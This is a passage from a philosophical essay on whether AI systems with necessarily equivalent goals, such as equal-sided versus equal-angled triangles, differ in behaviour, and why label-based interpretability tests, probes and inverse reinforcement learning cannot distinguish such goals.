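This argument uses a principle of *causal exclusion*. According to the principle, only one set of facts at a given time completely causes an effect, unless the effect has two independent causes, as when lightning strikes a house just as a lit match sets fire to the garbage. Marshall admits that some philosophers reject this principle, so he does not rest his case on it. The principle is strict, because it rules out an explanation most people would accept, that the wire got through because it was a triangle.

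Even if we reject causal exclusion, Sober still needs a reason to accept the angle claim that doesn't equally support the side claim.

One candidate is the principle that if two facts together cause something, their conjunction causes it too. It lets us infer the angle claim from the two facts about $W$. But if the modal theory is true, the conjunction of "$W$ is closed and straight-sided" and "$W$ has three angles" is the same fact as "$W$ is a closed straight-sided figure with three sides", so the principle supports the side claim as well. On that theory, the side claim needs no extra causal fact, so anyone who replies that it does, and that we could leave that fact out of the story, is assuming that the theory is false.

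To rule out the side claim, Sober could add the reverse principle, that if a conjunction helps to cause something, its conjuncts together help to cause it. $W$'s being closed and its having three sides plausibly did not together cause the output, so by this principle their conjunction did not cause it either. But the principle conflicts with the modal theory even without the machine. Suppose Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock. Necessarily, she either throws it or doesn't, so on the modal theory the fact that she throws it is the same as the conjunction of that fact with the fact that she either throws it or doesn't. The reverse principle then implies that her either throwing it or not throwing it helped to break the window, which is absurd.

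Anyone who accepts the reverse principle must therefore give up the modal theory, and does not need Sober's machine to refute it. Marshall makes the same complaint about Sober's own principle, which is that the machine does not respond to $P$-and-$R$. He also doubts that ordinary language supports the reverse principle. A sentence with "because" can be ambiguous in the same way as "Jane wants to go swimming and hiking", which can report one wish for a combined outing or two separate wishes. So "because it was closed and had three angles" need not mean "because it was closed and because it had three angles", even if it seems to.

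The remaining candidate is the popular idea that one fact causes another if the second would not have held without the first. If $W$ had not been a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, one of the detectors would have stopped it, so the angle claim is true. The same would have happened if $W$ had not been a closed straight-sided figure with three sides, so the side claim is also true.

Marshall has not proved that no other principle would work. He examines two attempts and says he can see no better one. Someone who finds the reverse principle compelling could also reject the modal theory because it conflicts with that principle. Marshall allows that the principle might be defensible if facts are structured like sentences and complex facts get their causal features from simpler ones. But then the argument would depend on the structured theory of facts, and Sober wanted the machine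 to provide a separate reason. Marshall's objection seems right on that point.

### The same problem with circles

A different pair of necessarily coextensive properties might make for a better machine. Marshall considers two descriptions of a circle: a closed plane figure whose points are all the same distance from some point, and one with constant curvature, meaning that it bends equally sharply everywhere.

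One of his machines has a separate curvature detector for each point of the wire. The detectors send their measurements to a processor, and if the measurements are all the same, the machine outputs the wire. By following this process, we can establish that the curvatures at the individual points together caused the output. We can't yet conclude that the circle's constant curvature caused it and that its points' equal distance from the centre did not. Getting from the many facts about individual points to the single fact of constant curvature raises all the problems that Sober faced with the triangle.

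The other machine uses a rod instead of a collection of detectors. It places the rod inside the wire, fixes one end, and extends the other until it touches the wire. Then it turns the rod through a full circle. If the rod keeps touching the wire without moving it, the machine outputs the wire. The rod would have failed to complete its turn if the wire's curvature had not been constant, even though the procedure looks like a way to measure distance from a centre. Marshall sees no grounds for saying that only one of these properties, constant distance from a centre or constant curvature, caused the output.

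He concludes that any machine of this kind presents a dilemma. If it has several detectors that measure different aspects of the wire, Sober's original problems return. If it has only one detector, or several that measure the same aspect, it is not even initially plausible that one of the two equivalent facts is the cause and the other is not.

Still, the rod machine and the curvature machine work differently, as we can see with a straight wire, which is not a closed figure. The wire has the same curvature everywhere, namely zero, but no point is the same distance from all of its points. If we tried it in both machines, the curvature detectors would all send the same measurement, while the turning rod would lose contact with the wire. This difference does not establish which fact about a *circle* causes the rod machine to output it, which was Marshall's question.

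### Two mechanisms for one property

The same is true of the angle machine and the side machine. Marshall accepts that $W$'s being closed and straight-sided, together with its having three angles, caused the angle machine to output $W$. He also thinks it plausible that both supporters and opponents of the modal theory should deny that $W$'s being closed and straight-sided, together with its having three *sides*, caused that output.

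A supporter of the modal theory can consistently hold that both machines detect a single property, being a triangle, and that one does it by way of angles and the other by way of sides. Even on her theory, having three angles and having three sides are different properties, because an open chain of four segments has three angles and four sides. They coincide only in closed figures.

Asking what the angle machine would have done with another wire is not enough to reveal this difference. If $W$ had not had three sides, the machine would have rejected it, because every wire without three sides either fails to be a closed straight-sided figure or has the wrong number of angles. By that test, having three sides looks like a cause of the output. To show that the angle detector does not respond to the number of sides, we need to give it wires whose numbers of sides and angles differ, which the closure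 detector would have stopped.

One way to get different results from the two machines is to cut the piece of wire while it is between the detectors. Suppose we put a wire triangle into each machine and cut it at one corner after it has passed the closure detector. It now has three sides but only two angles, so the side machine outputs it and the angle machine does not. Without a cut partway through, the two machines would give the same result for any piece of wire we put in.

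To learn how a network detects triangles, an inspector could try something similar by changing the network's internal state partway through its computation. She would not first have to decide whether being triangular and being trilateral are one property or two, because she would be testing for a difference between mechanisms, which Marshall's objections do not undermine.

But she would need the network to have separate parts. A machine that compared each wire with a stored set of triangular outlines might contain nothing that responds to angles or sides alone, leaving her no separate detector to test. Even in Sober's machine, testing the parts answers only some such questions. The cut triangle shows that the angle detector does not count sides. But every join in a chain, open or closed, makes both an angle and a corner, so no wire could show whether the detector counts angles or corners.

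## Whether the difference changes what an agent with the goal would do

The angle machine and the side machine output the same wires by different means. There is a strong argument that two agents using machines like these to decide which outcomes to pursue would behave the same way, and that an inspector who cares only about conduct can ignore the difference between them.

### Wanting as a disposition to act

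The argument comes from Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984), whose definitions Stanley quotes in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Neither definition mentions how you represent what you want or believe.

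Equal-sided and equal-angled triangles give a slightly richer pair of concepts than "triangular" and "trilateral". A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. A triangle with two equal sides fits its own outline when turned over, so the angles opposite those sides are equal. Applying this to each pair of sides gives three equal angles, and a similar argument shows that equal angles give equal sides. Suppose one agent wants a triangle with equal sides and another wants a triangle with equal angles. Any act that gets the first agent what it wants would also get the second agent what it wants. On Stalnaker's definition, the two agents therefore have the same dispositions and want the same thing.

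The phrase "bring it about" may distinguish equal sides from equal angles, but that doesn't give the two agents different things to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Richard Neville, the English nobleman known as the Kingmaker. It sounds right to say he brought it about that Edward was a king, but wrong to say he brought it about that Edward was a self-identical king, since Edward was already identical to himself. Perhaps someone who cuts a triangle with equal sides likewise brings about only the equality of the sides. The angles still come out equal, whether or not she gets the credit for them.

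Stalnaker also argued for coarse contents from what beliefs indicate. Under good conditions we have a belief only if it is true, so the belief indicates that truth, much as a tree's rings indicate its age. If two propositions are true in the same worlds, a state that indicates one also indicates the other. Stanley remarks that this argument presumably assumes that necessarily equivalent facts are the same fact, which Sober invented his machine to disprove. The argument from action doesn't rely on that assumption.

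Some philosophers doubt that desires are dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple theory on which Janet desires a yellow mango because she is disposed to get one, even though she can't be bothered to go shopping. Critics say that theories like this count too many things as desires. This objection matters less to someone inspecting an AI system than to a philosopher of mind, because the inspector wants to know what the system is disposed to do, whether or not its dispositions count as desires.

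### Equal utility in every world

Decision theory gives the argument a more exact form. We have already seen that necessarily coextensive goals $C$ and $D$ share one utility function, $U_C$, which is 1 where the goal is met and 0 elsewhere. The expected utility of an act $a$ is then

$$EU_C(a) = \sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid a)\,U_C(w) = P(C \mid a),$$

where $P(w \mid a)$ is the agent's credence (degree of belief) that $w$ is the actual world, given that she does $a$. So she chooses the act that she thinks most likely to achieve $C$, and the same act is best for $D$.

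The formula assumes that her credences are *coherent*, meaning that she spreads them over possible worlds and her credence in any proposition is the sum of her credences in the worlds where it is true. She then can't be more confident that a triangle has equal sides than that it has equal angles. If she were, someone could make money from her. Suppose her credence is 0.9 that the sides are equal and 0.6 that the angles are, and that she buys and sells bets at those prices. She pays 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the sides are equal, and accepts 60 cents for a promise to pay a dollar if the angles are equal. The two dollar payments either cancel out or never happen, so she loses 30 cents whatever the triangle is like.

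This kind of coherence requires more than logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a logically perfect agent can be certain that water is water but, before investigating, unsure whether water is H₂O. To satisfy the formula, she must treat all necessarily equivalent propositions alike, even when it takes chemistry to discover that they are equivalent.

The formula also assumes that agents choose between outcomes, not between descriptions of outcomes. According to *A non-monotonic intensional framework for framing effects* (2014), people whose choices depend on the wording of the options violate a principle of logic that expected utility theory borrows, not an axiom specific to the theory. The principle is that different descriptions of the same thing are interchangeable. So the argument shows that equivalent goals lead to the same choices for any agent the theory can describe,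 but it cannot show that a given AI system is such an agent.

### Two agents who have not proved the theorem

Suppose neither agent knows that a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles. Both have the same evidence and must choose between two triangles, X and Y. Someone has measured the sides of X carefully and its angles carelessly, and has done the reverse with Y. The agents' credences are in the first two columns.

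| Triangle | Sides equal | Angles equal | After learning the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

The agent that wants equal sides picks X, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. The agent that wants equal angles picks Y, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. They choose differently even though they share all their credences and their goals are met in exactly the same worlds.

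Once both agents learn the theorem, they can use measurements of the angles as evidence about the sides. To get the last column, suppose that both began with credence 0.5 and that errors in measuring the sides are independent of errors in measuring the angles. A credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 13.5 to 1 for X, or a credence of about 0.93. The odds for Y are about 9.3 to 1, or a credence of 0.90. Both agents now pick X. Under other assumptions about the measurements, Y might come out ahead, but then both would pick Y.

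So the difference in conduct depends on ignorance, as a defender of Stalnaker would reply. But he still has to describe the agents *before* they learn the theorem. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, link desire to action with a principle that mentions belief. If someone has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where $p$ is true, she is disposed to do what she believes will bring about $p$. Our second agent's desire is satisfied in exactly the worlds where it gets a triangle with equal angles, which are also exactly the worlds where it gets one with equal sides. Given ordinary beliefs, the principle therefore implies that it is disposed to pick Y and also disposed to pick X. To predict its choice, we need to know whether it thinks of its goal as a triangle with equal angles or as one with equal sides.

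Stalnaker could again say that the ignorance is about words. Stanley finds this natural for "an ophthalmologist is an eye doctor", which we would tell only someone who doesn't know what an ophthalmologist is, but strange for astronomical discoveries. Applied to goals, it means that the first agent wants to pick a triangle of which the words "its sides are equal" are true, and the second wants one of which the words "its angles are equal" are true. Those words could have meant something else, so there are possible worlds in which one goal is met and the other is not. This explains why the agents choose differently, but only by giving them goals that are no longer necessarily coextensive.

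Impossible goals raise the same difficulty as the impossible beliefs in Hartry Field's example of the compass and the coloured pencils. Thomas Hobbes hoped to square the circle, and the coarse theory can't distinguish this from wanting to find the largest prime number, though the two projects call for different work. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argue that even dispositions can have impossible conditions. A gifted mathematician called Heidi may be disposed to find a proof of a conjecture if there is one, although the conjecture is false and so has no proof. This doesn't make her disposed to find one if she is identical to the number seven.

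Here too, an agent that knew what was impossible would give up both projects. This is less reassuring when the mathematics is hard. It is easy to see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but if showing that two goals were equivalent required a proof nobody had found, an agent could spend years choosing by one description while its counterpart chose by the other.

### Partial success

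So far we have treated each wire as either a triangle or not, but an agent might give partial credit to wires that come close. Suppose one agent scores each wire by how many of three conditions it meets: its segments are straight, it is closed, and it has three sides. A second agent replaces the last condition with having three angles. As we saw with Sober's machine, an open chain of three segments has two angles, and an open chain of four segments has three.

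| Wire | Score with "three sides" | Score with "three angles" |
|---|---|---|
| Open chain of three segments | 2 | 1 |
| Open chain of four segments | 1 | 2 |
| Closed chain of four segments | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 |

Both agents like triangles best. If they can't have one, the first prefers the open chain of three segments and the second prefers the open chain of four. Learning a theorem won't make their preferences agree, because neither agent is mistaken about anything.

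But these scores are different functions because they assign different numbers to open chains. Open chains are possible objects, so as graded goals the scores were never necessarily coextensive. They agree only on which wires get full marks, and an inspector who looks only at that mistakes part of each goal for the whole.

Grant and Phillips-Brown describe a desire that is only partly stated. Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but she leaves the milk in the refrigerator because it has spoiled. They argue that she does want to drink milk, but that drinking just any milk would not satisfy that desire. Her statement is like "I live in Paris" from someone who lives in the Marais, true but not very specific. Their evidence is what she is disposed to do. If any milk would satisfy her desire, she would be disposed to drink the milk in the refrigerator. An inspector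 who has truly reported that a system wants triangles can use the same kind of evidence, by offering it only open chains and finding out which of them it prefers.

This reply doesn't cover one version of the objection. Suppose both agents care only about getting a triangle, and neither values a wire that falls short. They use their scores only to choose changes. Each starts with an open chain of four segments. It can add or remove a segment at one end, or join or separate the two ends, and it makes a change only if its score goes up. The agent that scores sides can remove a segment, which raises its score from 1 to 2, and then close the chain to make a triangle. (If it closes the chain first, it is left with a four-sided figure and no change that would raise its score.) The agent that scores angles starts at 2. Removing or adding a segment lowers its score to 1, and closing the chain leaves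 it at 2, so it makes no change.

These agents have the same goal in the strictest sense, but one may achieve it where the other cannot, because they differ in how well they search. An agent that looked two steps ahead would accept a temporarily lower score and get its triangle. So in this case, as with ignorance of the theorem, better reasoning would remove the difference.

### From triangles to quadrilaterals

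An agent may also apply a goal it learned on triangles to four-sided figures. Four-sided figures with equal sides are rhombuses, those with equal angles are rectangles, and only squares are both. Given a rhombus and a rectangle that are not squares, an agent whose goal is equal sides will choose the rhombus, and an agent whose goal is equal angles will choose the rectangle.

"Is a triangle with equal sides" and "is a triangle with equal angles" have the same extension in every possible case, but "has equal sides" and "has equal angles" do not. If the agents' goals are restricted to triangles, neither agent has any use for a rhombus or a rectangle. If the goals aren't restricted, they differed from the start, and the inspector missed this because she tested the agents only on triangles. She would then have made the CoinRun mistake of treating agreement in a limited range of cases as agreement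 everywhere.

This answer assumes that each agent already has a definite attitude to quadrilaterals, which an inspector could find. But an agent that has only dealt with triangles may not have one. Its past choices do not settle whether the restriction to triangles was part of its goal or only a feature of its environment. The agent may settle this when it first meets a quadrilateral, by applying whatever it has been using to recognise the triangles it wants. If so, that part of the goal did not exist earlier, so the inspector did not overlook it. The way the agent represents its goal would then help determine what the goal becomes.

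### When the agent's theory of the world changes

The same problem arises when an agent learns that the world is different from what it thought. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what it wants.

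De Blanc gives the example of an agent that believes a corridor has four places in a row and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. In every situation its model allows, this is the same as standing three steps from the left-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places, so three steps from the left-hand end is one step short of the right-hand end. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly go to the right-hand end, and that stopping one step short would be "stretching plausibility a bit".

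His proposed solution translates the goal automatically. Let $U_0$ be the agent's utility function on the old states. The method looks for a translation $\varphi$ that assigns to each new state $s$ a probability distribution over the old states $t$. The new utility function is then

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \varphi(t \mid s)\,U_0(t).$$

The method chooses $\varphi$ together with a translation in the opposite direction. It searches for the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent would see. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new corridor's middle place almost evenly between the old one's two middle places. The right-hand end got utility 1 and the other places got 0.

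The agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor, which helps to explain this result. If the translation treated the fourth of the five places as the old right-hand end, the old model would wrongly predict that the agent could see the end from there.

De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states. His method represents the old goal as the numbers (0, 0, 0, 1), which are the same whether the agent thinks of its goal as "the right-hand end" or as "three steps from the left". An agent using the method would end up in the same place under either description. But an agent that had stored its goal as a procedure, such as "go to the left-hand end and take three steps to the right", and kept following it would stop one place short. So whether a difference in sense affects what an agent does after a change of theory depends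 on how the agent carries its goals over to the new theory. De Blanc presents his method as a first attempt and says that it is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones.

A defender of the original argument can correctly object that the two descriptions of the corridor were never necessarily coextensive, because the corridor could always have had five places. But the agent's model left out that possibility, so an inspector with the same model would have "proved" that the descriptions agree in every possible case.

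Our theorem that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles has a similar weakness. The proof turns the triangle over and lays it on its own outline, which works on a flat sheet. On the surface of an egg, a small triangle can have three equal sides, each the shortest line between its ends, and one corner at the pointed end of the egg. The egg curves more sharply there, so the triangle doesn't fit its outline when we turn it over to swap that corner with another, and the angle at the pointed end is larger than the other two. An agent that has worked only with flat sheets and then has to choose among triangles on an egg must decide whether it wants equal sides or equal angles. "Triangular" and "trilateral" are safer, because the proof that matches corners with sides only involves counting ends and doesn't assume a flat surface.

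De Blanc suggests that we might stop distinguishing between doubt about which model is right and doubt about the state of the world within a model. We could give the agent a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and have it generalise to the rest. It would then be much like the agent that has learned about triangles and meets its first quadrilateral.

### Caring about reasons and frames

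An agent might care about why it acts as well as what it achieves. For example, it might want to pick a triangle because its sides are equal, and be dissatisfied if it had picked the same triangle for its angles. If offered a cheap, perfectly reliable sorter that measures angles, an agent that cared only about getting the right triangle would accept it, but this agent would refuse and measure the sides, even though it knows that a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles.

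An agent might have a goal about its own reasons, such as picking a triangle for its sides rather than its angles. Such an agent does behave differently, but only because it wants something different to be true. In some possible worlds it picks the triangle after measuring the sides, and in others it relies on the angles. The goal of picking the triangle for its sides is met only in the first kind of world. "I picked it for its sides" and "I picked it for its angles" are therefore not necessarily coextensive goals. A supporter of the modal theory can describe them as preferences for one mechanism over another, without fine-grained properties.

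Moral obligations seem to distinguish between equivalent goals even without such a preference, as in the earlier example of the duty to call your sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a detailed theory of "ought" by Federico Faroldi that allows for such distinctions. However, any act that complied with a duty to call her would also comply with a duty to call her while being identical to yourself, and vice versa. The distinction could affect what people do only if they cared which duty they were acting on, and they would then again be valuing their reasons.

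In *framing effects*, people act differently on equivalent descriptions. *The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) cites the finding that doctors tend to recommend surgery for some lung cancer patients when told that 90% survive the first month, and tend not to when told that 10% die in it. The two descriptions are necessarily equivalent, and the doctors' goals are presumably the same in both cases.

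Berto and Özgün point out that this isn't like failing to know a difficult theorem. The doctors understand both survival and mortality, and both sentences are easy to read. The explanation they favour is that the sentences have different topics. People can hold only a few things in working memory at once, so a doctor who is thinking about survival may not be thinking about death, even though she has everything she needs to make the connection. This complicates the claim that knowledge of a theorem removes the gap between our two agents. An agent could have the theorem in storage and still choose the wrong triangle because nothing brought it to mind. (A choice of words can also carry information. A surgeon who talks about survival may be hinting that she favours the operation.)

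*Against extensionality* (Bermúdez 2022) reports that people typically back-pedal when a framing effect like this is pointed out to them, and that showing them both descriptions together reduces it. That suggests a lapse of attention rather than a considered preference. But Bermúdez argues that other framing effects are rational and survive full knowledge. In his main example, from Aeschylus, the Greek fleet can't sail for Troy unless its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez holds that a complex situation can justify a complex response, and that we always choose between outcomes framed in some way.

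Even if Agamemnon is rational, his two frames are not necessarily coextensive. Artemis could have demanded something else, and Agamemnon could have killed Iphigenia without Artemis demanding it. So the example does not show that an agent could rationally treat equal sides and equal angles differently.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, doubts that Agamemnon's preferences conflict. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced, because the preference holds only if all else is equal. Likewise, Agamemnon can prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still decide to kill her when he takes everything into account. Lau accepts that some framing effects are rational. For example, a project may succeed only if we approach it with the right mindset.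 But then we are choosing the project *together with* the mindset, which is a different outcome from the project alone. If we include the frame in what the agent chooses, equivalent outcomes can keep equal value.

Lau does what we did for the agent that insisted on its ruler, which is to include the agent's way of thinking in the outcomes so that they count as different. The weakness of this approach is that we can use it whenever an agent treats two equivalent outcomes differently. It explains something only if the agent really values thinking about its choices in a particular way, as the ruler agent did. The doctors want their patients to live and don't seem to value thinking about the choice in a particular way.

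### Further training

In most of these cases, the agents would have acted alike if they had reasoned better, or their goals differed in some possible situation that the inspector had missed, or one of them valued its own reasons. The exceptions were agents that had to extend their goals to something new. People who train AI systems deliberately make them do this, and simple arithmetic shows how a difference in goals that doesn't affect what a system does now can affect what it learns next.

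Two simple systems could sort figures by adding up points. The side system gives one point for a triangle and one point for equal sides, and accepts a figure if the total is more than 1.5. The angle system follows the same rule but uses equal angles instead of equal sides. At this stage, both systems accept triangles with equal sides and angles and reject everything else, in every possible case.

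We now train each system to accept a square. When a system wrongly rejects a figure, a standard learning rule raises the points for every feature the figure has and lowers the threshold by the same amount, here 0.3. Equal sides are now worth 1.3 points in the side system, as are equal angles in the angle system, and both thresholds are 1.2. A square has equal sides and equal angles, so both systems now accept squares.

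| Figure | Both systems before training | Side system after | Angle system after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with equal sides and angles | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Any other triangle | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Square | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Rhombus with unequal angles | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Rectangle with unequal sides | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The systems had necessarily coextensive goals, neither valued its own reasons, and both received the same lesson, but one now pursues rhombuses and the other rectangles. Knowing the theorem about triangles would not have prevented this, because the learning rule doesn't use what a system knows.

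It is harder to say whether the inspector had failed to read their goals in full. Before training, a rhombus with unequal angles got one point in the side system and none in the angle system. The scores for partial success, which we counted as part of the goal, determined which open chain an agent would choose. Here both totals were below the threshold, and the difference between them affected nothing that either system did. If we counted these points as part of the goal, we would be using "goal" for how a system arrives at what it pursues, whereas Stalnaker's definition was about what it is disposed to bring about.

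Stalnaker's argument can be sound for agents whose goals stay fixed without guaranteeing anything about the same agents after further training. If the agents could foresee that training, they might even act differently beforehand, but that would be because they had different beliefs about their own futures.

Further training might not make the two systems agree again. The side system could never learn to accept squares and reject other rhombuses, because it registers nothing that distinguishes them. A real network might develop a new feature for this, or might have represented both sides and angles from the beginning. An inspector who wants to predict how further training will change a network's goal therefore needs to know which features the network already computes, including any that do not affect its current behavior.

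## Why tests that only sort cases cannot separate the two

To find out which features a network computes, an inspector usually collects figures, labels them, and looks for something in the network that matches the labels. This works for many features, but we have seen that no further figure can help her choose between "triangular" and "trilateral". A short proof extends this result to every test that relies on correct labels.

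### The proof

Let $X$ be the set of all possible inputs, including pictures nobody will ever draw. A concept $C$ gives each input $x$ a correct label $\ell_C(x)$, which is 1 if $C$ applies to the figure in $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. A *label-based test* $T$ takes a network $N$ and a labelling, and returns a verdict, such as a score or a yes or no. Suppose $C$ and $D$ are necessarily coextensive.

1. $\ell_C(x) = \ell_D(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$.
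2. Functions that give the same value for every input are one function, so $\ell_C = \ell_D$.
3. The verdict depends only on the network and the labelling, so $T(N, \ell_C) = T(N, \ell_D)$.

The proof holds however thorough $T$ is, even if $T$ reads every weight in the network and runs the network on every possible input. If $T$ chooses examples at random, its verdicts have the same probabilities for both concepts. Replacing yes-or-no labels with counts of sides or angles doesn't help either, because every closed figure with straight sides has as many sides as angles.

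A label-based test can still show that a network has neither concept, if the network sorts figures wrongly. The proof covers only tests that rely solely on labels for the whole concept. A tester who also labels open chains by their angles and by their sides gets two different labellings, as with the part-detectors in Sober's machine.

### Behaviour, probes and directions

A behavioural test gives the network some inputs and counts how often its answers match the labels. Most researchers already accept that this does not show which mechanism produced the answers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often look inside networks because many algorithms can perform the same task. But looking inside is not enough if researchers identify what they find by comparing it with labels.

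Take a probe. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations that the network has on input $x$, a simple probe computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p(x)$ is close to the label on as many examples as possible. An inspector who trains a probe for "triangular" and another for "trilateral", on the same examples and from the same starting point, gets the same probe twice.

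Another method computes a *concept direction* by averaging the activations on positive examples and subtracting the average on negative ones:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}\{h(x) : \ell(x)=1\} - \operatorname{mean}\{h(x) : \ell(x)=0\}.$$

If adding $v$ to a network's activations makes the network call squares triangles, researchers have good evidence that it uses this direction. But $v$ is the same list of numbers whether they labeled the positive examples "triangular" or "trilateral".

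Philosophers have also asked for more than accuracy from probes, though for other reasons. Williams and colleagues describe an argument by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that information in a language model counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce suitable behaviour. This rules out information that the model doesn't use, but a direction that the network uses to pick out triangles meets the requirement whether it is labelled "triangular" or "trilateral". Jacqueline Harding has criticised a method that repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it finds, for failing to separate the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. Better examples can help with ordinary confounds, such as "cat" and "cat-shaped thing", but "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to the same examples, so the method deletes the same directions in every round for both.

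### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of finding a reward that would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), infinitely many reward functions may fit the behaviour observed in one environment. A constant reward makes every course of action optimal, including the observed one, and rescaling a reward also leaves behaviour unchanged.

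*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this by grouping all the reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. Even with infinite data, a learning algorithm can identify only the group that contains the true reward function. The paper adds that this is often good enough, since computing the best policy requires only a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

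*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) mentions two common ways to make the groups smaller, adding assumptions and combining evidence from several sources or tasks. Neither would help with our pair, because a reward for triangular outcomes and a reward for trilateral ones are the same function. Even if the inspector had the agent's exact reward function, she would have no reason to prefer the word "triangular" to "trilateral".

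### What a representation tracks

Several leading theories of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another appeal to relations that also depend only on how cases are sorted. These theories therefore cannot separate the two concepts either.

Fred Dretske based content on information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the appeal of such views to cases like smoke meaning fire. For Dretske, an internal state $r$ carries the information that something is $C$ if the thing is certain to be $C$ given $r$, that is, if $P(C \mid r) = 1$. This relation cannot separate necessarily coextensive concepts, and neither can the indication in Stalnaker's argument for coarse contents.

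*Information and Content* treats this as a problem for theories of content in general, on the Fregean view that such theories should tell equivalent contents apart. A supporter of Dretske's approach can reply that a complex state gets its content from its parts, so a state built from an indicator of angles would differ in content from one built from an indicator of sides. This might well be right, but then the parts distinguish the concepts, and the inspector still has to find those parts.

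Other theories appeal to history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a state represents depends on biological functions, and they usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of dragonfly neurons that fire when a mosquito is near. The neurons might represent a mosquito, but they might equally represent something nutritious, because catching nutritious things also explains why the neurons spread.

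Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle such questions. He thought that if all and only the $F$s are $G$s, and a state was selected for representing things as $F$, we could equally say that it was selected for representing things as $G$. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that this swap is not allowed, because a state solves a survival problem only under certain descriptions, and branches of evolutionary theory such as foraging theory depend on using the right ones.

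The reply is strongest where one property could have occurred without the other. A biologist can ask how dragonflies would have fared in a place where mosquitoes were poisonous, and use the answer to decide whether selection favoured catching mosquitoes because they were nutritious or because they were mosquitoes. But suppose a bird survives by eating triangular seeds. Every triangular seed is also trilateral, so in every possible history, responding to either property feeds the bird equally well. The claim that selection favoured the response because of the seeds' angles, and not their sides, is the same kind of causal claim that Sober made about his machine, and it faces Marshall's objections. It is easier to defend the claim that selection favoured a particular *part* of the bird's brain for finding corners, but that requires the brain to have such a part.

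### What training can and cannot choose

Training a network resembles selection, since it keeps the changes that improve performance. It usually works by reducing a *loss*, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, \ell(x_i)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $d$ measures the error on one example. A trainer who wants the network to learn "triangular" and one who wants it to learn "trilateral" use the same $\ell$. If the rest of the training is also the same, the two networks change in exactly the same way at every step. The same is true for an agent that earns a reward for each triangle.

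Suppose one setting of the network's weights sorts all figures perfectly by their angles, and another sorts them perfectly by their sides. Both settings have the lowest possible loss on every data set. If training reaches one and not the other, the cause is the network's *inductive bias*, the tendency of its architecture, starting weights and training method to favour some solutions over others.

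For example, many image networks begin with filters that each cover a small patch of the picture. A corner fits into one patch but a long side doesn't, so such a network may learn to find corners more easily. Many trainers also add a penalty for large weights, which could favour whichever solution needs smaller weights. Neither bias depends on the word the trainer had in mind.

Before the network is perfect, the training examples can still affect whether it learns to detect corners or sides, even though every label is correct under both concepts. A half-trained corner detector might miss blunt corners, and a half-trained side detector might miss short sides. These mistakes raise the loss on different pictures, so a data set full of blunt corners could push the network towards detecting sides.

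### Quine's rabbit is a different case

Quine's rabbit example resembles this problem but differs in an important way. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, and translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, so the speaker would use "gavagai" on the same occasions if it meant "undetached rabbit part". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

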